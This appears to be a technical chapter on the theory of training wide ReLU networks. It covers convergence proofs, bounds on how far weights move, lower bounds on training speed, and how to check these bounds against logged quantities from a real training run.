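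Next comes the effect of movement. As long as no neuron moves further than R, the chance that a given neuron can switch for input x_i is at most about 0.8R. An entry H_ij changes only through neurons that switch for x_i or for x_j, so its expected change is at most 1.6R. All n² entries together change by at most 1.6n²R on average. By Markov's inequality, which says that a non-negative quantity exceeds 1/δ times its mean with probability at most δ, the total is at most 1.6n²R/δ with probability 1 − δ. The smallest eigenvalue cannot fall by more than this total. To keep it above λ₀/2, we can spend λ₀/4, which gives

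R = 0.157 δλ₀/n².

The set of neurons that could switch depends only on the starting weights, so the estimate holds for every weight matrix in the ball at once, including those that training reaches, which depend on the same random draw. The rest of the proof is deterministic once the starting weights are drawn.

With the smallest eigenvalue at λ₀/2 or more, the errors decay at least as fast as e^(−λ₀t/(2n)). One neuron moves at speed s_t/√m at most. Integrating gives

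‖w_r(t) − w_r(0)‖ ≤ R′ = 2√n ‖y − u(0)‖ / (√m λ₀),

where y is the vector of labels and u(0) the vector of initial outputs. At a symmetric start u(0) is zero and ‖y‖ = √n, so R′ = 2n/(√m λ₀).

The circle closes when R′ < R. Solving for the width gives

m > 163 n⁶ / (δ²λ₀⁴).

One factor of n comes from the slow decay and two more come from summing all n² entries of the Gram matrix. Because m appears under a square root, the resulting n³ becomes n⁶. Without a symmetric start, the initial error is random, and bounding it adds another factor of 1/δ.

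For the running example, R is about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ and the width is about 4 × 10²⁷. A network this wide is too large for any computer to store, but the theorem is still useful because the width is finite and does not depend on T or on the target loss.

### Steps of finite size

For gradient descent, Du and colleagues expand the squared error after one step:

‖e(k+1)‖² = ‖e(k)‖² + 2 e(k)·(u(k+1) − u(k)) + ‖u(k+1) − u(k)‖².

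For each input, the proof splits the neurons into those that started too far from zero to switch and those that might switch. The neurons that cannot switch behave linearly and contribute the Gram matrix term that makes the error fall. The others contribute a disturbance, which the proof bounds by counting those neurons as before. The last term arises because the steps are finite, and a small learning rate makes it negligible.

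The running example's learning rate, η = 0.001, is small enough for the main term to outweigh the quadratic term, but the worst-case bound doesn't show this. With the averaged loss, the main term lowers the squared error by a fraction of at least ηλ₀/n, and the quadratic term raises it by a fraction of at most η². These bounds guarantee a decrease only if η is at most of order λ₀/n, or about 0.00014 in the running example. The η² bound covers the worst case, in which all the inputs point the same way. For random inputs, the data constant B from the earlier loss bound gives a tighter estimate. B² is about 0.0173, so the bound on the quadratic term falls to η²B⁴, or about 3 × 10⁻¹⁰, against 1.4 × 10⁻⁷ for the main term.

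For gradient descent, summing a geometric series over the steps bounds each neuron's displacement by 4√n‖y − u(0)‖/(√m λ₀), twice the bound that integrating gives for gradient flow.

### Lowering the required width

Two of the estimates above are wasteful, and replacing them removes most of the n⁶.

Summing the changes over all n² entries of the Gram matrix gives a loose bound, because it allows every entry to change in the worst way at once. Let X be the matrix of inputs and ‖X‖ its operator norm, and suppose that a fraction p of the neurons can switch for any one input. The matrix of output gradients then changes by at most ‖X‖√p in operator norm. Since H is that matrix times its transpose, it is enough for p to be a small multiple of λ₀/‖X‖². The bound on a single neuron's movement is also loose, and ‖X‖ can replace √n there. With both changes, the condition becomes m of order n‖X‖⁶/λ₀⁴.

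Zou and Gu (2019) attribute this condition to Oymak and Soltanolkotabi in *An Improved Analysis of Training Over-parameterized Deep Neural Networks*. For random inputs in the running example, ‖X‖² is about 17. With the constants kept, the required width falls from 4 × 10²⁷ to about 5 × 10¹³, which is still far above 10,000.

Zou and Gu state their result in terms of φ, the smallest distance between two training inputs. They prove that λ₀ is at least a constant times φ/n². Substituting this lower bound gives widths of order n¹⁴/φ⁴ for Du and colleagues, n⁹‖X‖⁶/φ⁴ for Oymak and Soltanolkotabi, and n⁸/φ⁴ for Zou and Gu's theorem, which also covers deep networks. Theirs is the smallest of the three, but the comparison assumes the worst possible λ₀ for a given φ. In the running example, φ is about 1, so φ/n² is about a millionth, whereas λ₀ is 0.14. Ignoring constants, their condition requires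 10²⁴ neurons in this example, while the condition in terms of λ₀ requires about 10¹⁰.

A smooth activation helps more than any of this. According to *Optimization and Generalization of Gradient Descent for Shallow ReLU Networks* (Lei, Wang and colleagues, 2026), Oymak and Soltanolkotabi also showed that gradient descent converges on the squared loss if the square root of the number of weights exceeds the number of examples by a constant factor. The proof requires the Jacobian (the matrix of output gradients) to be Lipschitz in the weights, which excludes ReLU. The running example has a million weights and a thousand examples, so it would be at the edge of that condition, ignoring the constant factor.

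Another option is to choose starting weights that keep the smallest eigenvalue of the Gram matrix from being tiny. Park, Blöbaum and Kasiviswanathan (2025), in *Benign Overfitting of Two-Layer ReLU Networks in Fixed Dimension through Localized Initialization*, initialize nearly all the neurons so that each is active only on a small cap of the sphere of possible inputs. If the training inputs are further apart than the caps are wide, each of these neurons responds to at most one of them. This adds a multiple of the identity matrix to the Gram matrix, which raises every eigenvalue by the same amount. These neurons also move less, because the gradient of each contains at most one error instead of n, which lowers the bound by a factor of √n. They prove that the finite network then stays close to its infinite-width limit at all times, and that its weights converge to values that fit noisy labels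 exactly and still predict well on new inputs. The training time grows like n³ up to logarithmic factors.

### Distances that depend on the labels

The bound D ≤ 2ns₀/λ₀ gives about 14,000 for the running example, 14 times the norm of the starting weights. We get a much smaller bound by comparing the distance moved with the error removed, instead of bounding the speed and the duration separately. While the smallest eigenvalue is at least λ, moving the weights a small distance along the gradient reduces the length of e by at least √λ times that distance. The error can only fall from √n s₀ to zero, so the whole path has length at most √n s₀/√λ. With λ = λ₀/2, this is about 120.

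Both figures are for worst-case labels. The distance √(yᵀH⁻¹y) that Arora and colleagues give for the linearised network depends on the actual labels. Along an eigenvector of H with eigenvalue λ, each step moves the weights by η√λ/n times the current error. These movements form a geometric series whose sum is the initial error divided by √λ. The movements for different eigenvectors are perpendicular, so the squares of their lengths add up to yᵀH⁻¹y.

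The distance the real network's weights move is at most this value plus two corrections. The first is proportional to the size of the starting weights and comes from the random initial output. The second shrinks only like m^(−1/4), so the width m must be a large power of n before this correction is negligible.

For coin-flip labels in the running example, the formula gives about 63. If the labels are instead a linear function of the input, scaled to have a mean square of 1, moving every neuron by 0.2 along one fixed direction, up or down according to the neuron's sign, is enough to produce them. The total distance is then about 20.

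| Estimate for the running example | Labels | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Adding up bounds on the step lengths | any | about 14,000 |
| Comparing distance with error removed | any | about 120 |
| Linearised network, all eigenvalues | coin flips | about 63 |
| Linearised network, all eigenvalues | linear function | about 20 |

(All four rows presuppose a network wide enough for the circular argument to close, which a width of 10,000 is not known to be.)

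Arora and colleagues used the distance to bound the test error. If the loss lies between 0 and 1 and changes no faster than the output does, the test loss is at most about √(2yᵀH⁻¹y/n), whatever the width. For the coin-flip labels this bound is 2.8, which is uninformative because the loss never exceeds 1. This is expected, since coin flips can't be predicted. On two-class subsets of MNIST and CIFAR, they replaced a growing share of the true labels with random ones, and the measured test error and the value of the formula rose in nearly the same way.

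### The smallest eigenvalue on real images

For random inputs the eigenvalues of H are fairly similar, so relying on the smallest loosens the bound only moderately. In the running example, the bound guarantees that the loss halves within about 5 million steps, while the formula that uses all the eigenvalues gives a halving time of 1.2 million steps.

For photographs, however, the smallest eigenvalue is tiny because many of them resemble each other. Marreddy and Liu (2026), in *Label-NTK Alignments and A Tighter Convergence Bound in the NTK Regime*, trained a five-layer convolutional network on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images and plotted the loss next to the guarantee from the smallest eigenvalue. The guarantee was almost flat, while the real loss dropped quickly.

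This is because the labels have only small components along the slow directions. In five-layer convolutional and fully connected networks trained on CIFAR-10, the squared component of the labels along an eigenvector was roughly proportional to the square of its eigenvalue, except for the top few eigenvectors. For the residuals (the outputs minus the labels), the squared component was roughly proportional to the eigenvalue itself. Both patterns persisted during training.

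A pair of nearly identical inputs shows why. For inputs an angle θ apart, the small eigenvalue is of order θ, and its eigenvector takes the difference of the two labels. If similar inputs have similar labels, this difference is of order θ, so its square is of order θ². This is only an upper limit, because two similar inputs, such as two cat pictures, may have exactly the same label. The evidence for an exponent of 2 across the whole spectrum therefore comes mainly from the measurements.

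Under the residual pattern, Marreddy and Liu bound the loss from above and below by multiples of the trace of (I − ηK)^(2t)K, where K is the Gram matrix at infinite width and the loss is the sum of squares. This curve closely follows the measured loss curve. The pattern also changes the distance the weights travel. If the squared component of the initial error along each eigenvector is proportional to its eigenvalue, every eigenvector contributes equally to the squared distance. The distance is then the length of the initial error divided by the square root of the *average* eigenvalue. In the running example, the average eigenvalue is 1/2, so this distance would be 45.

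The smallest eigenvalue drops out of the rate but stays in the width condition of their theorem. For one hidden layer, the required width grows like the inverse tenth power of this eigenvalue, compared with the inverse fourth power in the proof by Du and colleagues. The theorem therefore explains the shape of the loss curve if the network is wide enough, but it doesn't show that the networks in the experiments are. It also assumes a smooth network.

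### With the logistic loss, the weights never settle

None of this carries over to the logistic loss. Its slope is never zero, so the weights keep moving even when the network classifies every example correctly. No finite displacement brings this loss to zero, so if training drives it towards zero, the weights must move arbitrarily far from where they started, and no bound on their displacement can hold for all T at a fixed width.

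How soon this matters depends on the data. If the outputs rose as fast as the Lipschitz bound allows, the neurons of the running example would move by less than 1 on average until the loss fell to about e^(−100), which would take a total learning time of at least 10⁴³. Coin-flip labels require far more movement because the pushes from different examples mostly cancel. In the linearised network, a displacement of D then typically raises the average of z = y f(x) by at most about 0.022D. Reaching a loss of 0.01 therefore takes a displacement of at least 200, or 2 per neuron if they all move equally. That is larger than a typical starting value of w_r·x, so the initial activation pattern will not persist.

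In practice, one can fix a horizon T and prove that the weights stay close to their initial values until then. The loss doesn't fall geometrically here, so the proof needs another way to bound the sum of the steps.

### Comparing with a reference network

Ji and Telgarsky measure the distance to a reference network V that already classifies the data well, using the same expansion of the squared distance as for the square-root bound. A ReLU network makes the expansion unusually clean. Doubling all the first-layer weights doubles the output, so the inner product of the output's gradient with the weights equals the output itself. With that fact and the convexity of the logistic loss, they obtain, for η ≤ 1,

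‖W(t+1) − V‖² ≤ ‖W(t) − V‖² − ηL(W(t)) + 2ηL_t(V),

where L_t(V) is the loss V would have if its neurons were on and off exactly as those of W(t) are.

Let ρ be the distance from W(0) to V, and suppose that L_t(V) stays at or below ε/4. Summing over the steps of a run with ηT = 2ρ²/ε shows that the average training loss is at most ε and that the final weights are within √2·ρ of V. The weights have therefore moved at most about 2.4ρ from W(0). This bound on movement depends on T only through ρ, which grows like ln(1/ε) because the outputs must rise by that much.

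The argument has a circular dependence here too, because the loss L_t(V) stays small only if few neurons have switched, which requires each neuron to have moved only a little. A neuron moves by at most (η/√m) Σ q_t, where q_t is the average size of the loss's slope at step t. Earlier proofs bounded this sum with the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which introduces a factor of √T and so requires a width polynomial in 1/ε. Ji and Telgarsky avoid this factor with an idea from the 1962 analysis of the perceptron, an early linear classifier. Each step moves the weights towards better classification by an amount proportional to ηq_t. Since the total displacement is at most 2.4ρ, the sum of the ηq_t is at most 4ρ/γ. Each neuron therefore moves by at most 4ρ/(γ√m).

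The margin γ is a positive number for which we can assign each neuron a direction of length at most 1, based on its starting weights, so that moving every neuron in its direction increases y f(x) on every training example at a rate of at least γ. Such a γ exists whenever no two inputs are parallel. If a plane through the origin separates the classes with an ordinary margin of γ₀, then γ = γ₀/2 works.

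Their theorem requires a width of

m ≥ 4096ρ²/γ⁶, with ρ = 4(√(2 ln(4n/δ)) + ln(4/ε))/γ.

This width is polylogarithmic in n and 1/ε, so it grows only as a power of their logarithms. With δ = 0.01 and ε = 0.01, increasing n from 1,000 to a million raises the required width by 23%. Under the n⁶ condition, with λ₀ unchanged, it would rise by a factor of 10¹⁸.

The dependence on the margin is much worse, since the width grows like 1/γ⁸. Even at the largest possible margin, γ = 1/2, the formula gives a width of 2 billion neurons. If the labels are random, drawn by fair coin flips, γ is at most of order 1/√n, so the required width is again polynomial in n, and the running example would need about 10²⁰ neurons.

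The condition may also be loose for noisy 2-XOR data, where the label depends on two of the d coordinates and no linear classifier can predict it. The known margin is 1/(60d), which gives a width of about 10³⁷ for d = 100. As a lower bound, Ji and Telgarsky prove only that a width of at most √(d−2)/4, which is two neurons for d = 100, fails to separate some of these data at the start with probability 1/2.

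### What the switching neurons cost

The 2026 paper by Lei and colleagues extends the comparison to any reference network and to a class of losses that behave like the logistic loss. Define

C = 3ηT L(V) + ‖W(0) − V‖².

If the network is wide enough, then up to step T the squared distance to V is at most C, the sum of ηL(W(t)) is at most C, and no neuron moves further than C/√m.

The proof has to bound the linearisation error that the switching neurons cause. Each of them adds at most its own movement divided by √m, so by Cauchy–Schwarz the error in the output is at most the displacement times the square root of the fraction of neurons that can switch.

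In the first 100 steps of the running example, about 8 neurons on average can switch for a given input. The proof needs a count that holds for all 1,000 inputs at once with probability 99%, so it allows for unlucky draws and uses about 350. The resulting error is at most 0.02, while the outputs can have changed by up to 0.105.

The required width stays small because the inequality for the loss multiplies this error by the current loss. Linearisation errors therefore matter less as the network learns, and their sum over the whole run is at most a small multiple of C. In Zhou and colleagues' squared-loss proof for deep ReLU networks, by contrast, each step could add a fixed amount, and the width had to grow with the seventh power of ηT.

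If a plane separates the two classes with margin γ₀, we can build the reference network by shifting every neuron by 4 ln(T)/(γ₀√m) along the direction that separates the classes, forward or backward according to its output sign. The reference has a training loss of at most 1/T and lies at a distance of 4 ln(T)/γ₀ from the start. With γ₀ = 0.5 and T = 1,000,000 steps, this distance is about 110, so training moves the weights by at most about 220. Training for a million times as many steps would only double this bound.

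The required width is again polylogarithmic, growing like the eighth power of ln T, and again large, at about 2 × 10¹⁸ for this example.

Ji and Telgarsky's bound on the test error falls like 1/(γ²√n). Lei and colleagues improve this to 1/(γ²n), up to logarithms, by using both the distance to V and the per-neuron distances to limit which networks training can reach.

### Deep networks

In a deep network, doubling all the weights multiplies the output by a power of two that depends on the depth, so the expansion fails. Li and colleagues instead prove that the output is almost linear in the weights near their starting values. For two sets of weights within R of the starting ones, the error of the linear approximation is at most of order L^(8/3) R^(4/3)/m^(1/6), up to logarithms, where L is the number of layers. The rest of the argument then holds, and the weights stay within √C of the reference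 network, with C defined as before.

The required width is of order L¹⁶/γ⁸, again up to logarithms. This is smaller by a factor of L⁶ than the width required by an earlier result for the same kind of data, but doubling the depth still multiplies it by 65,536. The dependence on the margin is the same as for one hidden layer.

All these proofs for the logistic loss cover only the part of training in which the neurons keep most of their starting activation pattern. Ji and Telgarsky list as an open question whether gradient descent learns something different once the weights have moved too far for that to hold.

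## Proving that training must be slow

The general loss bound allows the loss to fall exponentially fast. For the running example, it implies only that reaching a loss of one millionth takes at least about 6,600 steps, and each further millionfold reduction adds about 6,900 steps to this minimum. The minimum is always 1/η times a logarithm. Actual training can take far longer, as it does with coin-flip labels.

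Proving a longer minimum training time requires extra information about the problem. Researchers have used targets that networks with small weights approximate badly, data that the bends in the network's graph never reach, and starting weights at which the gradient is almost zero.

### Targets that need large weights

Wojtowytsch and E studied networks under mean-field scaling, with the learning rate multiplied by m. They trained everything: each neuron's output weight a_r, its weight vector w_r and a bias b_r. Let N be the average of a_r² + ‖w_r‖² + b_r² over the neurons. Under gradient flow, the loss falls at a rate equal to the neurons' mean squared speed, and √N cannot grow faster than their root mean square speed. So

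d√N/dt ≤ √(−dL/dt).

The weights can grow only while the loss is falling. Integrating over time and using the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

√N(t) ≤ √N(0) + √(t(L₀ − L_t)),

which is the square-root bound on displacement in another form. E and Wojtowytsch (2020), in *On the Banach Spaces Associated with Multi-Layer ReLU Networks*, derive the same bound for each layer of a deeper network. For one hidden layer, it means that N grows at most linearly in time. In the long run it grows more slowly still. If we start the clock at a late time s, the weights can use only the loss that training has yet to remove after s, and this amount shrinks to zero as s increases. So N(t)/t tends to zero.

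The size of the weights limits which functions the network can represent. The path norm of a mean-field network is the average over its neurons of |a_r| times the sum of the absolute values of the entries of w_r and b_r. It is at most a constant multiple of √d · N, so it grows at most linearly in the training time t.

The last step is to find a target that only networks with a large path norm can approximate well. For a well-chosen set of n points in the unit cube [0,1]^d, every network with path norm κ has an average near the points that differs from its average over the whole cube by at most about κ/√n. But some functions that change no faster than their input are zero near all n points and still have an average of order n^(−1/d) over the cube. A network that approximates such a function well must have a gap of the same order between its two averages, so κ must be at least of order n^(1/2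 − 1/d). With a smaller path norm, the error remains of order n^(−1/d), which is κ^(−2/(d−2)) when written in terms of κ.

Wojtowytsch and E combine the two parts. The path norm grows at most like t, and the loss is half the squared error, so for a suitable target the loss on new data cannot fall faster than t^(−4/(d−2)). The theorem holds for any width, including infinite width, and any number of training examples. For d = 100, the exponent is −4/98. If the loss followed this rate exactly, halving it would multiply the training time by about 24 million.

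The theorem is weaker than its rate suggests. For any γ above 4/(d−2), it guarantees that the loss exceeds t^(−γ) only at some arbitrarily late times, which can be extremely rare. In Na and Yang's version of the proof, the target is hard to approximate at a sequence of scales, and their example of a suitable sequence begins 2, 16, 134 million, 2²⁵⁶. The theorem therefore gives no minimum loss after, for instance, a million steps. It also adds little at a fixed width, because a finite network generally cannot fit such a target exactly, so its loss levels off above zero anyway. It matters most for infinitely wide networks, which could approximate the target as closely as we like if their weights grew fast enough.

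### Smoother targets and an experiment

Na and Yang asked whether training is still slow when the target is smoother, with r continuous derivatives for r below d/2. Such a function can still vanish near n points, but its average over the cube is then only guaranteed to reach order n^(−r/d). The same argument gives a rate of t^(−4r/(d−2r)), which the table shows for d = 100.

| Continuous derivatives r | Fastest guaranteed-impossible rate starts beyond | Growth in training time to halve the loss at that rate |
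|---|---|---|
| 1 | t^(−0.04) | about 24 million times |
| 2 | t^(−0.08) | about 4,100 times |
| 5 | t^(−0.22) | about 23 times |
| 10 | t^(−0.5) | 4 times |

When the target has r ≥ 17 derivatives, the theorem no longer rules out decay faster than 1/t. When r > d/2 + 1, every such target has a finite path norm, at least with ReLU, so this obstacle disappears. Na and Yang also cover activations that grow faster than linearly, such as the square, with a somewhat larger exponent, but there the width is finite and the hard target may depend on it.

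Wojtowytsch and E tested the effect with 1,500 ReLU neurons and 20,000 training examples drawn uniformly from the cube [−1,1]^d. They used two targets, both scaled to a mean square of about 1. The first was the difference between the distances to two opposite points, which has a finite path norm, and the second was a difference of two maxima over the coordinates, which does not. For the first target, the loss fell at least as fast as t^(−1.5), and the loss curves in different dimensions were virtually indistinguishable. For the second, training became noticeably slower as the dimension rose. The network's path norm levelled off at around t = 7 for the first target and kept rising slowly for the second, which is consistent with the growth inequality.

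The experiment also shows why the theorem has to be about the loss on new data. With only 4,000 examples in 250 dimensions, the training loss for the harder target fell very quickly while the loss on new data rose.

These proofs assume mean-field scaling, which keeps the starting path norm small. Under the kernel scaling of the running example, the path norm starts at about 8,000 and this starting value scales like √m, so the network can fit the data even if its weights grow slowly. The proofs also assume gradient flow, which links the speed of the weights to the fall in the loss. Na and Yang leave open whether momentum would help, and whether anything similar holds for the losses used in classification. The inputs are assumed to be spread evenly over the whole cube, and the target is a worst case that the proof shows exists but does not construct. Photographs are not spread evenly over a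 cube, and nobody has shown that their labels resemble the worst case.

### Kinks that never reach the data

For some data, training does not merely take long but never succeeds. Holzmüller and Steinwart (2020), in *Training Two-Layer ReLU Networks with Gradient Descent is Inconsistent*, proved this for networks with a single number x as input:

f(x) = c + Σ a_r ReLU(w_r x + b_r).

The graph of f consists of straight pieces, and neuron r puts a kink at x = −b_r/w_r. The biases usually start at zero, which puts every kink at x = 0, so the untrained network is linear on each side of zero. To fit a curved pattern in the positive inputs, training has to move some kinks in among them.

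The smallest example has six data points: (−3, −1), (−2, 2), (−1, −1), (1, 1), (2, −2) and (3, 1). On each side of x = 0, the best straight line through the three points is zero everywhere, which gives a loss of 1. Six hidden neurons are enough to fit all the points exactly. Yet with high probability gradient descent never gets the loss below 1, and this probability approaches certainty as the network gets wider.

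The network learns the slopes of its two lines so quickly that the kinks barely move. As long as no kink reaches a data point, a slope and an intercept on each side determine the network's predictions on the data. Gradient descent acts on the errors in these four numbers almost as a fixed linear map. Two of the map's rates are of order m and mostly govern the slopes, which all m output weights adjust together. The other two are of order 1 and mostly govern the intercepts. If the best lines pass through the origin, the intercepts are nearly right from the start, and the errors are close to zero after a training time of order 1/m.

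During that time, a hidden weight or bias moves at a speed proportional to its output weight, which starts at around m^(−1/2). An output weight moves at a speed proportional to its hidden weight, which starts at around 1. Multiplying speed by time gives the displacement rates of the theorem, up to an arbitrarily small power of m:

| Parameter | Largest displacement, at any time |
|---|---|
| Hidden weights w_r and biases b_r | order m^(−3/2) |
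| Output weights a_r and output bias c | order m^(−1) |

A kink sits at −b_r/w_r, so even a small change in the weights can move it far if w_r is close to zero. Among m random hidden weights, the smallest is typically about 1/m in size. Ignoring constants, a displacement of m^(−3/2) then moves its kink by at most m^(−3/2)/m^(−1) = m^(−1/2), or around 0.01 at a width of 10,000. The data keep a fixed distance from zero, so no kink reaches them. Holzmüller and Steinwart make this rigorous by showing that the true gradient always equals Li and Liang's pseudo gradient.

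A learning method is consistent if its error on new data approaches the best possible error as the number of examples grows. Holzmüller and Steinwart's main conclusion is that gradient descent is inconsistent for a whole family of one-dimensional distributions, however long it runs, when the width increases more slowly than the number of examples and the learning rate shrinks faster than 1/m. Wider networks can represent better predictors, but training does not find them. For a fixed dataset, training can still get stuck at a poor predictor at any width, even with far more neurons than examples. An adversary could cause this failure on almost any one-dimensional dataset by adding three suitable points.

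The theorem is consistent with the proof by Du and colleagues that a wide enough network reaches zero training loss, because that proof requires that no two inputs be parallel, and inputs on a line through the origin are all parallel. Drawing the biases at random has the same effect as adding a constant entry of 1 to every input. Different inputs are then no longer parallel, and the kinks start out scattered along the line. With enough neurons, some kinks already lie between the data points, so none has to move. The resulting network may still predict poorly on new data.

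The argument therefore relies mainly on zero biases and parallel inputs. The learning rate of at most order 1/m is standard for a network without a scaling factor in front. The condition on the intercepts is more delicate. In Holzmüller and Steinwart's simulations, with 10,000 runs per setting, the probability that a kink crossed a data point fell roughly as m^(−1/2). When they shifted all the labels up by a constant, which breaks the condition, the probabilities were similarly low for small networks but stopped following this pattern for larger ones.

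They also trained networks of up to 8,192 neurons for a million steps on data in the plane, using 33 points on three concentric rings. Kinks reached the data more often than in one dimension, but the probability of this still fell as the width grew. Even when a kink reached the data, the loss often failed to improve on the best fit by separate straight lines. This setting still differs greatly from the running example, where 1,000 inputs in 100 dimensions point in unrelated directions and the neurons' boundaries separate them before training begins.

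### Starts with almost no gradient

A simpler argument assumes only that the loss is high everywhere within distance r of the starting weights and that the gradient norm there is at most G. With learning rate η, each step in this region moves the weights by at most ηG, so gradient descent needs at least r/(ηG) steps to leave it, and the loss stays high until then.

This gains nothing in the running example. Halving the loss takes a displacement of at least 0.29, and within that distance the gradient bound is at most 1.29, so it takes at least about 227 steps, whereas following the residual size step by step gave 347. The argument becomes powerful when G is tiny.

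Deep networks can easily have tiny gradients. Take a network that multiplies its input by 50 weights, each starting at 0.5, and train it to turn 1 into 1. The output starts at 0.5⁵⁰, about 10⁻¹⁵, and the derivative with respect to any one weight is about as small. Even when every weight has reached 0.6, the derivative is only about 10⁻¹¹. With η = 0.001, getting from 0.5 to 0.6 takes more than 7 trillion steps, and the output is then still practically zero.

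Dai and Heckel (2019), in *Channel Normalization in Convolutional Neural Networks avoids Vanishing Gradients*, prove a version of this for convolutional networks, which slide a small filter of weights along the input. Their network is linear, has a single channel and learns to produce one target signal from one input. A Fourier transform splits the training problem into separate problems, each involving a product of one number per layer. With a standard random start, the gradient near the initial weights is exponentially small in the depth. They consider a region whose radius is also exponentially small, but the gradient is smaller still, so gradient descent needs exponentially many steps to leave the region. This holds even for learning rates that grow exponentially with depth.

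Their theorem relies on the strong assumption that the target is larger than the input by a factor that grows exponentially with depth. The slowness also comes from the network's design, not the difficulty of the task. In their experiments, a five-layer ReLU network with 32 channels failed to fit an image it had the capacity to represent. With channel normalisation, which rescales the output of every channel to a fixed mean and variance, the same network fitted the image quickly. They repeated this with 100 randomly chosen photographs.

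### Targets the starting network cannot detect

A shallow network does not multiply many weights together, but its gradient can still be tiny if the target has almost no correlation with anything the network computes near its starting weights. *An initial alignment between neural network and target is needed* (Abbe, Cornacchia and colleagues, 2022) defines a measure of this correlation, called the initial alignment. It is the squared correlation between the target and a neuron's output, averaged over the random starting weights, for the neuron with the highest average. Anyone with enough labelled examples can estimate it without training the network.

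The inputs have d entries, each +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the targets are also ±1. The theorem applies when alignment falls faster than any power of d. In that case, no fully connected network of polynomial size with independent, identically distributed starting weights can reach even a slight but noticeable correlation with the target in polynomially many steps. The training is noisy gradient descent, which adds random noise to every entry of the gradient. The hard target is an extended version of the original, with many additional inputs, more than d in total, that have no effect on the label.

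The proof shows why the additional input entries are needed. Any target on such inputs is a weighted sum of products of entries, such as x₁x₄x₇. A random ReLU neuron correlates noticeably with every product of a few entries, so a target with negligible alignment consists almost entirely of products of many entries. The starting weights don't favour any entry, so a network that learns the target must be equally able to learn every version of it with the entries shuffled. With many irrelevant entries, these versions are nearly uncorrelated with one another, and the noise hides the small differences between their gradients.

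The bound is quantitatively weak. If the extended target has d² inputs, an alignment of order d^(−17) guarantees only that the final correlation is at most of order d^(−2) times the learning rate, the number of steps and other factors that may be large.

Abbe and colleagues also trained two-layer ReLU networks on three targets with 100 inputs. The networks learned the majority vote but generalised poorly on the product of three inputs and on a "staircase" of products of up to nine, whose alignment was about a twentieth that of the majority vote. Gradient descent is known to learn products of three inputs in polynomial time but did not do so here within 100 epochs, so these results are only limited evidence about which targets are hard to learn. On pairs of image classes such as cats and dogs, large differences in alignment went with large differences in accuracy, but the theorem does not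 cover the convolutional networks they used there.

### Parities and the choice of starting weights

The shuffling argument does not work for the full parity, the product of all d inputs, because shuffling the inputs leaves it unchanged. Abbe, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025) found in *Learning High-Degree Parities* that the difficulty of learning it depends on how the weights are initialized.

With normally distributed starting weights, a two-layer ReLU network does no better than guessing after any number of steps that is less than exponential in d. To prove this, they compare the gradient on the true labels with the gradient on coin-flip labels. Let ε bound the average squared distance between the two, and let τ be the size of the noise in each gradient entry. After T steps the accuracy is at most

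1/2 + T√ε/(2τ).

If ε were 10⁻²⁰ and τ were 0.001, raising accuracy from 50% to 51% would take at least 200,000 steps. For the parity, ε is exponentially small in d. This argument does not require the weights to stay near their starting values. The noise may move them far, but they move almost exactly as they would if the labels were random.

The proof uses the correlation loss, −y f(x), whose gradient does not depend on the network's current error. With this loss, the average gradient on coin-flip labels is zero, so training is a random walk, which is easy to describe. For other losses, Abbe and colleagues have only numerical evidence that the gradients stay uninformative.

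If every hidden weight starts at exactly +1 or −1, the same parity becomes easy to learn. The inner product w·x then equals d minus twice the number of entries where w and x disagree, and whether that number is odd or even determines the parity of x, up to a sign that depends only on w. Each neuron's squared correlation with the target is of order 1/d, not exponentially small. With about d⁴ ReLU neurons, one step of gradient descent on the output weights gives perfect accuracy.

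Learning still succeeds if normal noise with a standard deviation of order 1/d is added to the ±1 weights, but fails if the standard deviation is above some constant. The outcome between these two levels is unknown. In experiments with 50 inputs and a network with three hidden layers, accuracy fell as the noise increased. Drawing the weights from −2, −1, 1 and 2, or setting a fraction of the ±1 weights to zero, also prevented learning.

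The noise assumption also matters. Other work has shown that specially constructed networks can learn parities with stochastic gradient descent on small batches, which can detect signals that are lost in noisy averages.

None of these results limits how fast the training loss can fall on a small dataset. Suppose the 1,000 inputs of the running example were random strings of 100 signs, scaled to length 1, and each label was the parity of its string. The average gradient over all possible inputs would be practically zero, but the gradient on the 1,000 examples would have norm about 0.022, just as it does for coin-flip labels. A wide enough network could fit the examples and still do no better than chance on new ones. Parities are also an extreme case, because flipping any one sign always flips the label, whereas changing one pixel in a photograph of a cat usually doesn't change what it shows.

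## Checking a bound against a real training run

The bounds on displacement and loss hold for every dataset that meets their assumptions, so they are usually larger than the values measured in a single run. Logging a few quantities during training shows how much larger, and often why. It also shows when a run has broken an assumption, for example because the loss has risen above its starting value.

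### What to log

Save a copy of the starting weights. Then, as training proceeds, record five numbers:

- the displacement D
- the path length η Σ ‖∇L‖_F, which is the total length of all the steps so far
- the sum η Σ s_t
- the largest per-neuron displacement
- the share of switched neuron-input pairs

A neuron-input pair has switched if the neuron was on for that input at the start and is now off, or the reverse. The running example has ten million pairs, so checking them only every few steps saves time.

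The table gives calculated values for the running example after 100 steps, with two different datasets.

| Logged quantity | Random inputs, coin-flip labels | A thousand copies of one example |
|---|---|---|
| Displacement D | 0.0022 | 0.069 |
| Path length | 0.0022 | 0.069 |
| η Σ s_t | 0.1 | 0.098 |
| Largest per-neuron displacement | about 0.00003 | 0.00098 |
| Switched pairs out of ten million | about 8 | about 2,000 |

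For plain gradient descent on this network, D cannot exceed the path length, which cannot exceed η Σ s_t. If the logged values break this order, the code differs from the set-up in the proofs. The inputs may have norm greater than 1, or the loss may omit the factor 1/2, doubling every gradient. With momentum or Adam, a step is not η times the current gradient, so the path length should be the sum of the norms of the optimiser's actual updates.

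The gap between D and the path length shows how much the steps cancel one another. The gap is almost zero in both columns because the gradient barely changes direction in 100 steps. Training on one example at a time would give a path of about 0.07 but a displacement of only about 0.0074, as in a random walk.

The gap between the path length and η Σ s_t measures how much the examples cancel one another within a step. With random inputs and labels, the path length is 0.022 times η Σ s_t. Replacing the constant 1 with the data constant B, about 0.13 here, lowers the bound from 0.1 to 0.013. The remaining factor of 6 comes mostly from the labels, which do not line up with the directions the inputs share.

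Multiplying the largest per-neuron displacement by √m = 100 and comparing the product with D shows whether a few neurons account for most of the movement. If only one neuron had moved, the product would be 100 times D. For the random inputs, the product is 0.003 and D is 0.0022, so the movement is spread fairly evenly across the neurons.

A per-neuron displacement of 0.00003 allows about 240 switched pairs, but only about 8 switch. A neuron's movement has only a small component along any one input, and about half of the movements are away from the threshold.

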